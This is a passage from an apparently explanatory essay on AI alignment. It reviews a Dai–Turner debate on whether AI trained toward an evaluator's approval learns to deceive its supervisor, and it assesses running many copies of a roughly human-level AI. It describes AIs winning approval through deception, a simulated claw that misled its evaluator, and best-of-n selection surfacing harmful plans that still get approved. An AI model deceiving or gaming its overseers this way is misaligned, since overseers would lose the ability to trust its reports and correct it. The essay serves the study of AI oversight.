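Dai's main reply was that people already have the kind of mind Turner recommends, and they still fall for bad ideas. Turner answered that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win followers. Dai thought many harmful religions and ideologies came from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves. If so, people often find dangerous ideas even with the limited searching they do, and an AI as capable as a whole society might need to search at least as much. Turner accepted this as some evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed, but he did not think it affected his case against making an evaluator's verdict the goal.

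Dai's reply shows that an AI that cares about its task can still fool itself and then sincerely pass the mistake on to its supervisor. It doesn't show that such an AI would search for ways to fool the supervisor, so Turner's objection to the sixth premise still holds where the premise concerns the AI's own planning.

The objection is much weaker against the other half of the premise, which concerns training. Turner said explicitly that he was criticising what a trained AI aims for, not the use of an evaluator during training. But training on approval can itself find misleading behaviour, as it did with the simulated claw, which was not aiming for anyone's approval. Dai also asked how anyone would produce the child who cares about hard work. Turner said he did not know how to do it perfectly, but it must be possible because such people exist. He suggested rewarding the child for working hard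 and explaining what the reward was for. Developers already do something close to this, and it may produce either child, since both behave well while they are young.

The central difficulty is that an AI of doubtful alignment may have a reason to deceive its supervisor even if approval was never its goal. An AI that cares about its task has no reason to deceive a supervisor who wants the same thing. But an AI that cares about something else, or wants diamonds more than its supervisor would like, has a reason to win approval by deception. Turner grants that an AI with bad values would be deadly. His proposal would make supervision safer if developers could tell that it had worked, but supervision is meant to protect people in case the AI's values are bad.

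### Stopping at about human level

A participant in the 2021 discussion of Yudkowsky's sentence machine argued more simply that nobody needs an AI powerful enough to break its operator. Developers could instead run many copies of a roughly human-level AI, which could divide large problems into small parts and might together accomplish a great deal. A strong enough search would still defeat the supervisor, but developers would try to keep the third premise from applying by stopping before the AI's options widen that far.

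The reply was that "roughly human level, and aligned" may be a much narrower target than "as highly rated as possible". It drew on Yudkowsky's argument that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but could not imitate one without pencil and paper.

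The comparison is only partly fair, because the proposal doesn't need an exact imitation of anyone. An AI could be better than people at some things and worse at others and still be useful and easy to supervise. The risk depends on whether it is better than people at the things that mislead supervisors. Current systems are not reassuring, since they are already more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations.

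Running many copies also brings back some of the search that the proposal was meant to avoid. A thousand copies that each consider a thousand different plans are together as likely to find a harmful plan that would win approval as one AI that considers a million. The danger is greatest if someone picks the highest-rated proposal from all the copies, because that is best-of-n again. It is smaller if each copy does its own small task and people check the results separately, although Vaid's experiments suggest that people would also have to keep the copies from learning one another's tricks.
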